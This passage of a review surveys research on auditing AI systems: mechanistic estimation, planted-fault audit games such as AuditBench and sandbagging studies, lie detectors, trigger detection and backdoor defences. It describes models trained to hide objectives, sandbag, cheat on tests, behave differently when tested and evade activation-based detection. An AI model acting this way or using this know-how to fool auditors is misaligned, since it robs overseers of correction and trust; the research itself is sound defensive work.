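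ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such estimates are possible for every network. An auditor who averages the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gets an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, some algorithm can match or beat that error in about the same time if it is given the network's weights and a suitable explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The explanation could just state the average, so ARC also requires the algorithm to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

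The algorithm has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a rough calculation gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. If nothing in the network's structure indicated the same output elsewhere, a mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep 0 for the rest. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

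ARC believes this because it thinks a large departure from a rough calculation needs a cause. Say a program reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when the rough calculation suggests 50%. Different parts of the program may be reusing the same bits, and the explanation could include that. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the program happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. In that case there is no deeper reason for the 49%, but the explanation can list those ten bits, and the algorithm can then check all 1,024 combinations.

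ARC expects these explanations to be in a formal language, and possibly as long as the network's own description and just as incomprehensible to people. If the principle is right, explaining a mechanism could make an audit much less work even if no human auditor could follow the explanation.

### Estimates for untrained networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that did better than sampling for one kind of network. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, has several layers of nodes, with every node in one layer connected to every node in the next. Wu and colleagues set the network's weights at random. They then estimate that particular network's average output over inputs whose values are each drawn from a Gaussian distribution, without running the network on any input.

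Their method works out how the values in each layer are distributed, starting from the inputs. For example, suppose the total arriving at a node is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the node's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The average total at a node in the next layer is the sum of these average outputs, each multiplied by the weight of its connection.

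The simplest version tracks only the averages and one number for the overall spread. More accurate versions also track how the values of two, three or four nodes vary together, using statistics called cumulants. Cumulants of order three and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so tracking them helps correct for how the real distribution differs from a Gaussian. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n nodes per layer, its mean squared error shrinks as 1/n^K. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough accuracy target, sampling takes about n times as long as their method. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested the method on ReLU networks experimentally.

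In networks with 256 nodes per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, tracking cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling. This method's error grows with depth, while sampling's doesn't. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

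Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of a rare event, that a node's total exceeds 3, in networks with four hidden layers. Sampling 5,695 random inputs is less accurate on average than guessing zero if the event's probability is below one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the mechanistic method had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, at about one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to roughly one in 50 million. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't have to find an input that causes the event.

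These networks were all untrained, with random weights, and performed no task. The results show that an algorithm can sometimes estimate rare-event probabilities from a network's weights with less computation than by running trials, but they include no estimate of how often any working AI system fails.

### What trained networks would require

The method works on random networks because the totals in each layer are nearly Gaussian and small corrections are enough. Training can make particular combinations of nodes matter far more than they would by chance, and a method that ignores those combinations may be badly wrong. But it can't track them all, because a layer with 10,000 nodes has over 400 trillion combinations of four.

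ARC therefore wants to give the algorithm "advice" about which combinations to track. It compares the problem to a proof by induction, in which the untrained network is the base case and the inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice each time training adjusts the weights. One possibility is to describe the weights as partly structured and partly random, and to apply Wu and colleagues' method only to the random part. ARC hopes that building the explanation would take no longer than training the network, so doing both would take roughly twice as long as training alone.

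So far, ARC has reported partial progress on networks with a very wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the network's weights stopped being random during training. They see training as the main application of their estimates, because a developer could use them to penalise a dangerous event that never appears in the training samples.

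The method is also hard to apply to a working AI system because it needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, which exists for board games but not for conversations with a chatbot. Wu and colleagues list handling inputs known only through examples as an open problem. The auditor still needs an automated judge to recognise catastrophic outputs, and ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than the judge could learn to fool it.

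The algorithm also wouldn't check whether the advice is true. ARC considers this acceptable when the advice comes from a procedure that runs alongside training. A version that checked the advice might take longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, so a billion times longer for a network with a billion weights. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible. An outside auditor who wasn't present during training would have to trust whoever produced the advice, usually the developer.

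## What audit experiments show about access to a model's internals

Researchers have so far derived proofs and estimates from a network's mechanism only when the network was small or its weights were random. Nobody can yet explain a large language model's mechanism that completely. An auditor might still learn something useful from the model's internals, and several teams have tested this by planting faults in models and having auditors look for them. Some auditors had black-box access and saw only inputs and outputs, while others had white-box access and could also read the weights or activations.

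### Does an auditor have to understand the model?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that behavioural tests may be good enough for evaluating a model's capabilities, but not its alignment. A capability evaluation checks whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to other computers, while an alignment evaluation checks whether it would try.

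Suppose a model knows how to make a biological weapon but deliberately answers the auditor's questions wrongly. The auditor can train the model on correct answers to some of the questions and then test it on the rest. Training adjusts the weights to make correct answers more likely, so it should remove the deliberate mistakes. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger says a model could prevent this only by "gradient hacking", or thinking in ways that steer its own training. He expects gradient hacking to be very difficult until models are well beyond human ability. The method is weaker if the auditor can grade answers but can't write good ones. The auditor then has to reward the model's own good answers, and there are none to reward if the model never tries to give them.

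This kind of training doesn't help with alignment, because a deceptive model already gives the answers the auditor wants, so there is nothing to correct. Hubinger therefore proposes that evaluators judge how well the developer understands what sort of model it has built and why training produced it, with stricter requirements for more capable models. He doesn't require a particular method for gaining that understanding, and he would keep behavioural tests as well.

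Nobody knows how to measure understanding. Hubinger lists the assumption that each kind of evaluation depends on, and for evaluations of understanding he writes "???". Asking developers to predict how their model will behave in new situations wouldn't be enough, because they could train a similar model and watch what it does without being able to explain the behaviour.

In a follow-up comment, Hubinger adds that a measure of understanding must cover worst cases. A score averaged over a set of inputs has the same weakness as a behavioural test on those inputs. An explanation could match the hospital's dosing program on nearly every patient record and still leave out the lethal doses.

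Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks work. He used to believe that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The usual argument is that a deceptive model can easily say what an auditor wants to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. In May 2025, Nanda wrote that he no longer accepted this. Without a breakthrough, he expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people.

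Interpretability tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and Nanda doesn't see how an auditor could show that this part contains nothing dangerous. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. Researchers also have no independent record of a model's computation to check their explanations against. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

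Nanda still wants auditors to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect checks. If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%, but if they miss the same faults, the second adds nothing. So a method that reads activations can be useful even if it is no more accurate than questioning the model, as long as it makes different mistakes. Nanda is also more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model has a fault than to show that it has none.

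Experiments with planted faults don't settle this disagreement, because they measure how well auditors find faults rather than how well they understand the model. Hubinger himself regards these experiments as a way to compare tools, since an auditor can identify the odd model in a group without understanding any of them. But the experiments show what successful auditors relied on.

### A hidden objective

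In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published one of these games. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send the model inputs and read its replies did not.

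The comparison can't separate the benefit of having the weights from the benefit of having the training data, so it is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. If the training data contains documents about an odd objective, an auditor can find them with a text search, without examining the model's activations. With one model and four teams, the comparison also gives only a rough idea of how much the weights and data help together. The experiment can't be repeated with the same people because they now know the answer.

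### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison by replacing the human teams with an AI agent that could start afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

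The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder version of this training used examples of evasive answers, and the tougher version also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

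The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An automated judge counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With every tool, the agent could also use ordinary chat. The table gives the success rates across all models for some of the tools.

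| Extra tool | Needs internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | no | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | no | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model must continue from, written by a helper model | no | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | no | about 35% |
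| Adjusting the activations to make the model more honest | yes | 22.3% |

The best three tools were all black-box. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the tougher training.

The most successful black-box tools seem to have worked by exposing what the models had trained on. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but helped much less on those trained on conversations. One model favours Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked the same questions while posing as users from different companies, and found the behaviour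 in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour. An auditor who had the training data could have read about the behaviour there.

White-box tools helped mainly by suggesting topics to ask about. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which people can label. One model argues against AI regulation, and the agent found this behaviour once in 16 runs without the autoencoder and eight times with it, because the tool showed features related to government and regulation. The agent then asked the model about specific laws. Neither the agent nor the tool explained how the model came to be biased against regulation. On the same model, the agent succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words,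 and 15 times with two of the black-box tools.

The agent sometimes had a useful lead but still guessed wrong. One model was built to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expect. The sparse autoencoder showed features for programming-competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Adjusting activations to increase honesty also made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that such problems may lessen as agents improve.

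The agent did worst on the models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training against confession. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded on them only 22.2% of the time, and no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat. Even these figures may overstate the agent's ability, because it had ten guesses and every model had a planted behaviour, conditions that favour an auditor who suspects everything.

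### When some of the suspects are harmless

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave their auditors harmless models as well as sandbagging ones. A sandbagging model hides what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. The auditors, a team of three or four people, received five models and their test results, and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, they had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, be at most 50% confident that any harmless model was, and give evidence that a referee could follow.

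In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas guessing by coin toss would get 2.5 right on average. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging.

The auditors had relied heavily on transcripts and prompting, and the harmless models often looked suspicious because they had odd habits, such as switching languages. Linear probes did better. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using weights learned from examples of honest and deceptive answers. The sum shows how much a new answer resembles the deceptive ones, but not why the model produced it. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many of the tests, but they also raised false alarms about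 models with harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors had trouble deciding what score should count as suspicious, so they didn't know how far to trust the results.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. This raised their score to two out of five. They found the sandbagger they had missed because its results improved sharply after it trained on a single correct answer. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored every sandbagger's full performance, but training on a different test didn't.

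This fits Hubinger's claim that training can expose hidden capabilities. The auditors needed permission to change the weights, but they didn't have to read them or explain anything. The method was worse at telling sandbaggers from harmless models, because training also improved some harmless models. That matters if the auditor has to accuse somebody of hiding something. If the auditor only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, the score after training is more useful than the score before it, whatever caused the difference. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested to remove any sandbagging.

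Taylor and colleagues built the sandbaggers to perform well only when a password appeared in the input. They warn that training may restore the performance of such models more easily than it would for a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. After the game they tried other white-box methods, including sparse autoencoders. Some looked promising, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The study covered ten models across a practice game and the final game, with one team of auditors, so they don't offer a general detection rate.

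### How much access a trained detector needs

Some of Taylor and colleagues' auditors could train the models, and others could not. Goyal and colleagues varied access in small steps, and also varied the number of queries and the size of the detector. Their detectors were small neural networks trained on examples with known answers. They trained the detector 64 times for each combination, with different random choices each time.

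In the first task, a detector had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. (A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories.) The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers trained for this task. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. For detectors that weren't too small, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. The internals helped less because the detector was estimating a difference between two averages of the outputs. Once an auditor has the outputs for a set of inputs, the internals add no information about the difference on those inputs, so the auditor mainly needs more inputs.

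In the second task, the developer might cheat by running a different input from the one the auditor asked about and reporting that result. For example, it might return the decision on a different loan applicant. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the detector scored a manipulated response higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the detector did no better than chance, however much data it had. Giving it the classifier's raw score instead raised the rate by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer added 0.05, probably because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost.

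The detector had learned to detect when activations didn't match the input that supposedly produced them. It didn't need an explanation of how the classifier reaches its decisions. The experiment assumed that the developer substitutes another real input and truthfully reports all the activations for it. A developer who also invents activations to fit the auditor's question would be harder to catch. An auditor who has some trustworthy answers can do without activations, for example by mixing inputs with known answers into its questions, as in Gur and colleagues' protocol for testing linearity.

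The third task was to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. The detector scored 0.90 on the same scale with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. It scored 0.92 with one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts. Further layers added at most 0.01 each. So for this task, a company could withhold most of a model's activations and still allow a nearly complete audit. But the benefit of access depended on the model. The detector scored 0.91 on one model and 0.78 on another when given only the text of the replies.

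These results held only for the kind of lie the detector had trained on. With full access and all the data, it scored 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. It did about as well as guessing on one of the other kinds, in which a model chose a wrong answer under pressure to avoid harm. More training data slightly worsened average performance on new kinds of lie, and more access sometimes worsened it too. Goyal and colleagues think the detector may partly have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for other reasons.

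A detector that explains nothing usually has this weakness. Its accuracy is an average over the examples it was given, so Hubinger's warning applies to it. An explanation of how models lie might carry over to new kinds of lie, or show in advance that a detector would fail on them. None of the three tasks tested this, because no auditor in them had such an explanation.

### Looking for a fault without knowing what triggers it

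Training a lie detector requires examples of lies, but an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no examples to collect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) propose a method for that situation. It looks for behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, such as a reply triggered by a particular phrase.

The auditor starts with the suspect model and a public model that presumably lacks the hidden behaviour. It runs both on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and trains the public model until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the public model learns only the suspect's ordinary behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those where their activations differ most.

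In effect, the auditor reconstructs the suspect from random samples, then treats the reconstruction's errors on rare inputs as signs that the suspect behaves unusually there.

One of the suspects that Haselhorst and colleagues tested quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with the Harry Potter books. They compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts, which another language model had written with no information about any trigger. No group contained the trigger itself, but the difference for prompts about Harry Potter was six standard deviations above the average, and for prompts expressing an obsession with some fictional world it was 2.7 above. Someone who saw those two groups near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

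They repeated this with 12 suspects from several model families. The score in the table is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first in the list. The last column gives the average score for a random order.

| Suspect models | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models with planted triggers | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| A sandbagging model | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| A model that cheats on programming tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
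| Qwen2.5, for censorship of Chinese political topics | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, for the same | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because only one group was relevant to the cheating, and Haselhorst and colleagues concede that some groups were placed close to the triggers. The language model that wrote the groups also judged which were relevant. For DeepSeek, neither of the two relevant groups was among the first ten listed, so an auditor who read only those ten would have learned nothing about censorship.

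The method needs white-box access to the suspect model, but not its training data or an explanation of its mechanism. It shows the auditor where to look, and a person then has to work out what the hidden behaviour is. The auditor also needs prompts that resemble the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary prompt resembles it, and the auditor may get no warning. The behaviour must be rare too, because the copy would learn any behaviour that ordinary prompts set off.

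Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to build a Harry Potter model that would escape detection, using a training penalty that kept its activations close to the public model's. The hidden behaviour became unreliable, and they conclude that a model can't escape the method without giving up the behaviour. That conclusion is open to some doubt, because in one version the model still quoted Voldemort on 48% of the prompts that should trigger it, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st out of 518. An auditor reading the top ten would have missed the group, and a behaviour that works about half the time may be enough for whoever planted it.

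### Planted faults and natural ones

In all of these experiments except the one on censorship, researchers planted the faults so that they could tell whether an auditor's answer was right. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model briefly on a single narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. The censorship results offer some support for this. Companies had trained those two models for general use, and the signal was far weaker than for any planted trigger. But two models are a small sample, and the comparison can't show whether their developers intended the behaviour.

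Planted faults can also be harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that came up with sandbagging on its own might write down its plan where an auditor could read it. The researchers who built the sandbaggers were also trying to defeat a particular team of auditors, which developers don't try to do in ordinary training. However, Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about its strategy might adapt when auditors try to expose it.

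The way researchers plant a fault can matter more than the auditor's tools. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% when models had learned 14 behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% when models had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the tougher training. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which training methods produce faults most like those of future systems. An auditor whose tool found 80% of planted faults therefore can't assume that it would find 80% of natural ones.

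## Systems that detect the test or were built to pass it

How often auditors find planted faults depends on who planted them and how. The guarantees of property testing don't depend on this, because they also cover functions designed to fool a particular tester. In the linearity test, a dishonest lender may know exactly how the auditor picks the forms, but the lender has to commit to a program before the auditor draws them at random. Spreading the errors cleverly therefore can't raise the program's chance of passing above the test's usual limit.

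These guarantees don't cover a system that changes its answers in response to earlier questions, because it isn't a fixed function. They also don't cover a system that behaves well only on inputs that look like a test.

### Behaviour that appears mainly in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an audit can be when a system behaves differently in testing and in use. The modelled system has an internal switch that depends on the input, and while the switch is off, its outputs are identical to those of a safe system. The switch is on for at most a share ε of test inputs, but for at least a share δ of inputs in real use. This can happen even if the system doesn't recognise tests. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on few snowy roads, and whose owner lives where it snows.

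Suppose a chatbot's switch is on in one test conversation out of 100,000 and one real conversation out of ten, and the chatbot does harm whenever it is on. In about 90% of audits with 10,000 test conversations, the switch never turns on. The auditor then sees exactly what a safe chatbot would have produced, so it must report the same rate of harm for both chatbots. The true rates are 0% for the safe chatbot and 10% for the other, so the auditor's two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points, an average of 5. Since this happens in about 90% of audits, the average error across both chatbots is at least 4.5 points.

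Srivastava's bound for m random test inputs is

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m,

where L is how much more harm the system does, on average, with the switch on. (The direct argument gives twice as much, so the constant is cautious.) If mε is at most 1/6, the bound is at least 5δL/24. Extra test inputs reduce it much only once their number is comparable to 1/ε, which is 100,000 for the chatbot. With 300,000, the auditor would turn the switch on at least once with probability 95%, as the 3/p rule also says. Even then, the auditor would learn only that the switch exists. How often it will be on in real use depends on the users, and the test inputs contain no information about that.

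The result is much weaker for an auditor who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. The bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about two in a million for the chatbot. In that proof, the inputs that turn the switch on are scattered at random, so they are as rare in use as in the test. An auditor who reported zero harm without testing anything would be nearly right. To make the harm large in use, Srivastava has to assume that someone outside the audit holds a cryptographic secret. Srivastava writes in the paper's summary that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk, but for auditors who choose their inputs this way, the claim depends on that assumption.

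The proofs also assume that the system shows no trace of the switch while it is off. Srivastava points out that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have such a switch. The paper doesn't measure how often models recognise a test. It cites two works, one of which is a study of flattery, for the claim that models can do this.

To apply the bound to a real model, researchers would have to measure L as well as the model's ability to recognise tests. A model that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway has L = 0, so its test results are accurate. An auditor can narrow the gap between ε and δ by replaying inputs recorded in real use. If the chatbot can't distinguish recordings from live conversations, replaying 30 recordings has a 96% chance of turning on its switch.

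### A mistake in the bound for probes

Srivastava also considers an auditor with a probe that reads the system's internals and reports whether the switch is on. Let α₁ be how often the probe is right when the switch is on, α₀ how often it is right when the switch is off, and γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. The paper states that the auditor can estimate the risk in real use to within r, with error probability at most η, from

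(18 / (γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and as many test inputs.

This comparison is unfair to the black-box auditor, which had no inputs from real use. If it had them, it could run the system on them and average the harm. By the inequality Srivastava uses, it would need about 740 inputs to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a probe that is right 90% of the time, the formula above gives about 62,000 inputs of each kind.

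The proof for probes in the preprint's version of 20 February 2026 is also wrong. The method estimates the average harm with the switch on and with it off, correcting each estimate for the probe's errors, and the paper claims that the corrected estimates are right on average. Suppose the switch is on for 10% of inputs, the system does harm exactly when it is on, and the probe is right 90% of the time. The true risk is 10%, but the paper's formulas give about 1.2%, however many inputs the auditor collects, because an algebra mistake drops a factor equal to the switch's frequency. In the corrected formulas, the probe's readings cancel out, leaving the average harm over inputs from real use, which the auditor could calculate without a probe.

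The same proof still includes an abandoned attempt to verify an earlier constant. The bound for random test inputs follows from a short, standard argument that doesn't depend on any of this. A probe might still help where nobody can recognise the harm from the output, but this theorem doesn't show how much.

### Questions that destroy the evidence

A system can also react by making the auditor's next question harder to answer. For example, a company might see which records an auditor has requested and shred the related ones. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma study a formal version of this in *Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (2021). In their model, the auditor queries the values of a function. After each query, an adversary who has seen all the queries so far can erase up to t of those values. If the auditor later asks for an erased value, it gets no answer.

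An auditor can still test linearity by making its final query hard to guess. The ordinary test would fail, because an adversary who has seen the auditor query x and y can erase the value at x + y. Instead, the auditor queries 20 random forms, then picks an even number of them at random and queries their sum. There are about half a million possible sums. An adversary who erases 1,000 values after each query has erased at most 20,000 of them, or 4%, so the auditor will probably get an answer to compare with the earlier ones.

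Testing whether a list of whole numbers is in ascending order becomes impossible even if the adversary erases only one entry per query. For example, a list of a million entries can be divided into neighbouring pairs, where the first pair contains only 1s and 2s, the second only 3s and 4s, and so on. In a sorted version, each pair contains one of its two numbers twice, chosen by coin toss. In an unsorted version, each pair contains both numbers in random order, so about half the pairs are the wrong way round, and about a quarter of all entries would have to change to put the list in order. Whenever the auditor reads one entry, the adversary erases the other entry in that pair. The auditor therefore sees only one number from each pair it checks, and in both versions that number is equally likely to be either of the two possible ones, so reading more entries doesn't help.

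If the adversary had erased a tenth of the entries before the audit, at least 80% of the pairs would still be complete, and checking a few of them would expose the dishonest list. The adversary succeeds only because it can see what the auditor reads before choosing what to erase. Violations of linearity are harder to hide because each value appears in a very large number of possible checks.

An adversary that changes values is more dangerous than one that erases them, because the auditor can't tell which answers to distrust. Kalemaj and colleagues' linearity tester also works against this adversary. Their tester for quadratic functions, whose formulas can also multiply two answers together, handles only erasures. An auditor with its own copy of an AI system can often avoid the problem by restarting the system from the same saved state before each question, which makes the system a fixed function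 again.

### Defending one input at a time

Even a fixed function may have a backdoor, a hidden exception that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently, even with access to all of the system's weights.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. The defender doesn't have to find the exception in advance, only to judge whether the input it has just received is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

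1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a function f* from the same class that differs from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees a full description of the function it receives, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose the original function f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f with an exception at the trigger and then remove the exception, so the defender would receive a function that looks normal.

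If the defender has unlimited computing power, its smallest possible chance of failure is proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This chance never exceeds 50%, because the defender can always guess. Suppose the class consists of scorecards over 100 questions, so d is 101, and the altered scorecard differs from the original on at most one form in a million. The defender records the suspect program's decisions on about 200,000 random forms and uses them to predict the decision on the form in question. More than 80% of these samples contain no form on which the two scorecards differ, so all their recorded decisions match the original's. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the program's decision on the form in question. With the best known prediction method, it fails about 0.15% of the time.

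The rarer the exception, the larger the samples the defender can use without encountering it. Rarity therefore makes this defence more reliable, even though it also makes failures harder to find by random testing.

The defender protects itself by repeatedly reconstructing the program. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the reverse isn't true. One counterexample is a class of functions that each assign random outputs to all inputs. No efficient learner can predict such a function, yet any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find one that differs only slightly from the original.

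### A defence that reads the mechanism

Decision trees are a more natural case where defence takes less work than learning. A decision tree is a series of questions in which the earlier answers determine the next question, and each branch ends in a decision. When every form is equally likely, the defender only needs to count the questions that led to the tree's decision on the given form.

For example, say the trees have at most 1,000 branches, and ε is 2^−40, about one in a trillion. A branch with 20 questions applies to only one form in 2^20, so a random form has less than a 0.1% chance of landing on a branch at least that long. Let a be the number of questions on the trigger's branch in the original tree, and b the number in the altered tree. The two trees disagree on every form that matches the trigger's answers to all of those questions, which is at least a share 2^−(a+b) of forms. This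 share can't exceed 2^−40, so a + b is at least 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 20, so b is almost certainly above 20. A defender who raises an alarm at 20 questions therefore makes each kind of mistake less than 0.1% of the time.

This defence runs the tree once and needs no other data. The defender uses one fact about how the tree reached its decision, without analysing the rest of the tree. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and they have few other examples. A similar check on logical formulas can fail unless the defender first rewrites the formula, because some ways of writing a formula make an exceptional input look ordinary at every step.

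If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, because such programs can be written to hide how they work so well that the defender does hardly better than guessing. Much is unknown about the cases in between. Christiano and colleagues had no natural example of a class of programs that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

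They study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is in training. They point out that the comparison is flawed because the attacker's method in the game must work for a random trigger, while training puts no such restriction on when a deceptive system misbehaves. They also doubt defences based on relearning the function, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A check on the mechanism might work better if it could recognise when the system concludes that it is in training. The defender might also have records of the training process, which the game doesn't provide.

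### Removing a fault without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a hidden exception harmless without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method, self-correction, queries the model at random related inputs instead of at the input of interest.

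They give the attacker different powers than Christiano and colleagues do. The attacker may choose the input it wants to corrupt, but not the correct answers or the distribution of inputs. The defender needs to see only the model's inputs and outputs, but it has to know that the correct answers nearly follow a certain kind of rule. The only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check on a sample of correctly labelled cases.

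Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of n measurements, and inputs are spread evenly over a known region without dents or holes. To correct the model's output at an input x, Goldwasser and colleagues draw two inputs that lie on a line with x, each of which is uniformly random when taken alone. The linearity test's queries, a random input y and then x − y, don't work here because x − y may lie outside the region. The model is probably accurate at both of the drawn inputs, so the defender extends the line through their two outputs to x, repeats the process, and takes the median result. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the correction itself needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the weights would take on the order of n labelled examples.

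The method loses precision, however. In a region with 100 dimensions, nearly all the volume lies near the boundary, so the two inputs are typically 98% or 99% of the way from x to the edge. If the model's outputs there are wrong by 0.001 in opposite directions, the extended line can miss the correct value at x by about 0.2. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/2,000 on most inputs. The attacker can still influence the answer within the guaranteed margin. If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a refined version uses labelled examples to stop the attacker from pushing the answer up or down on average. The method also extends to polynomials, but it loses much more precision there.

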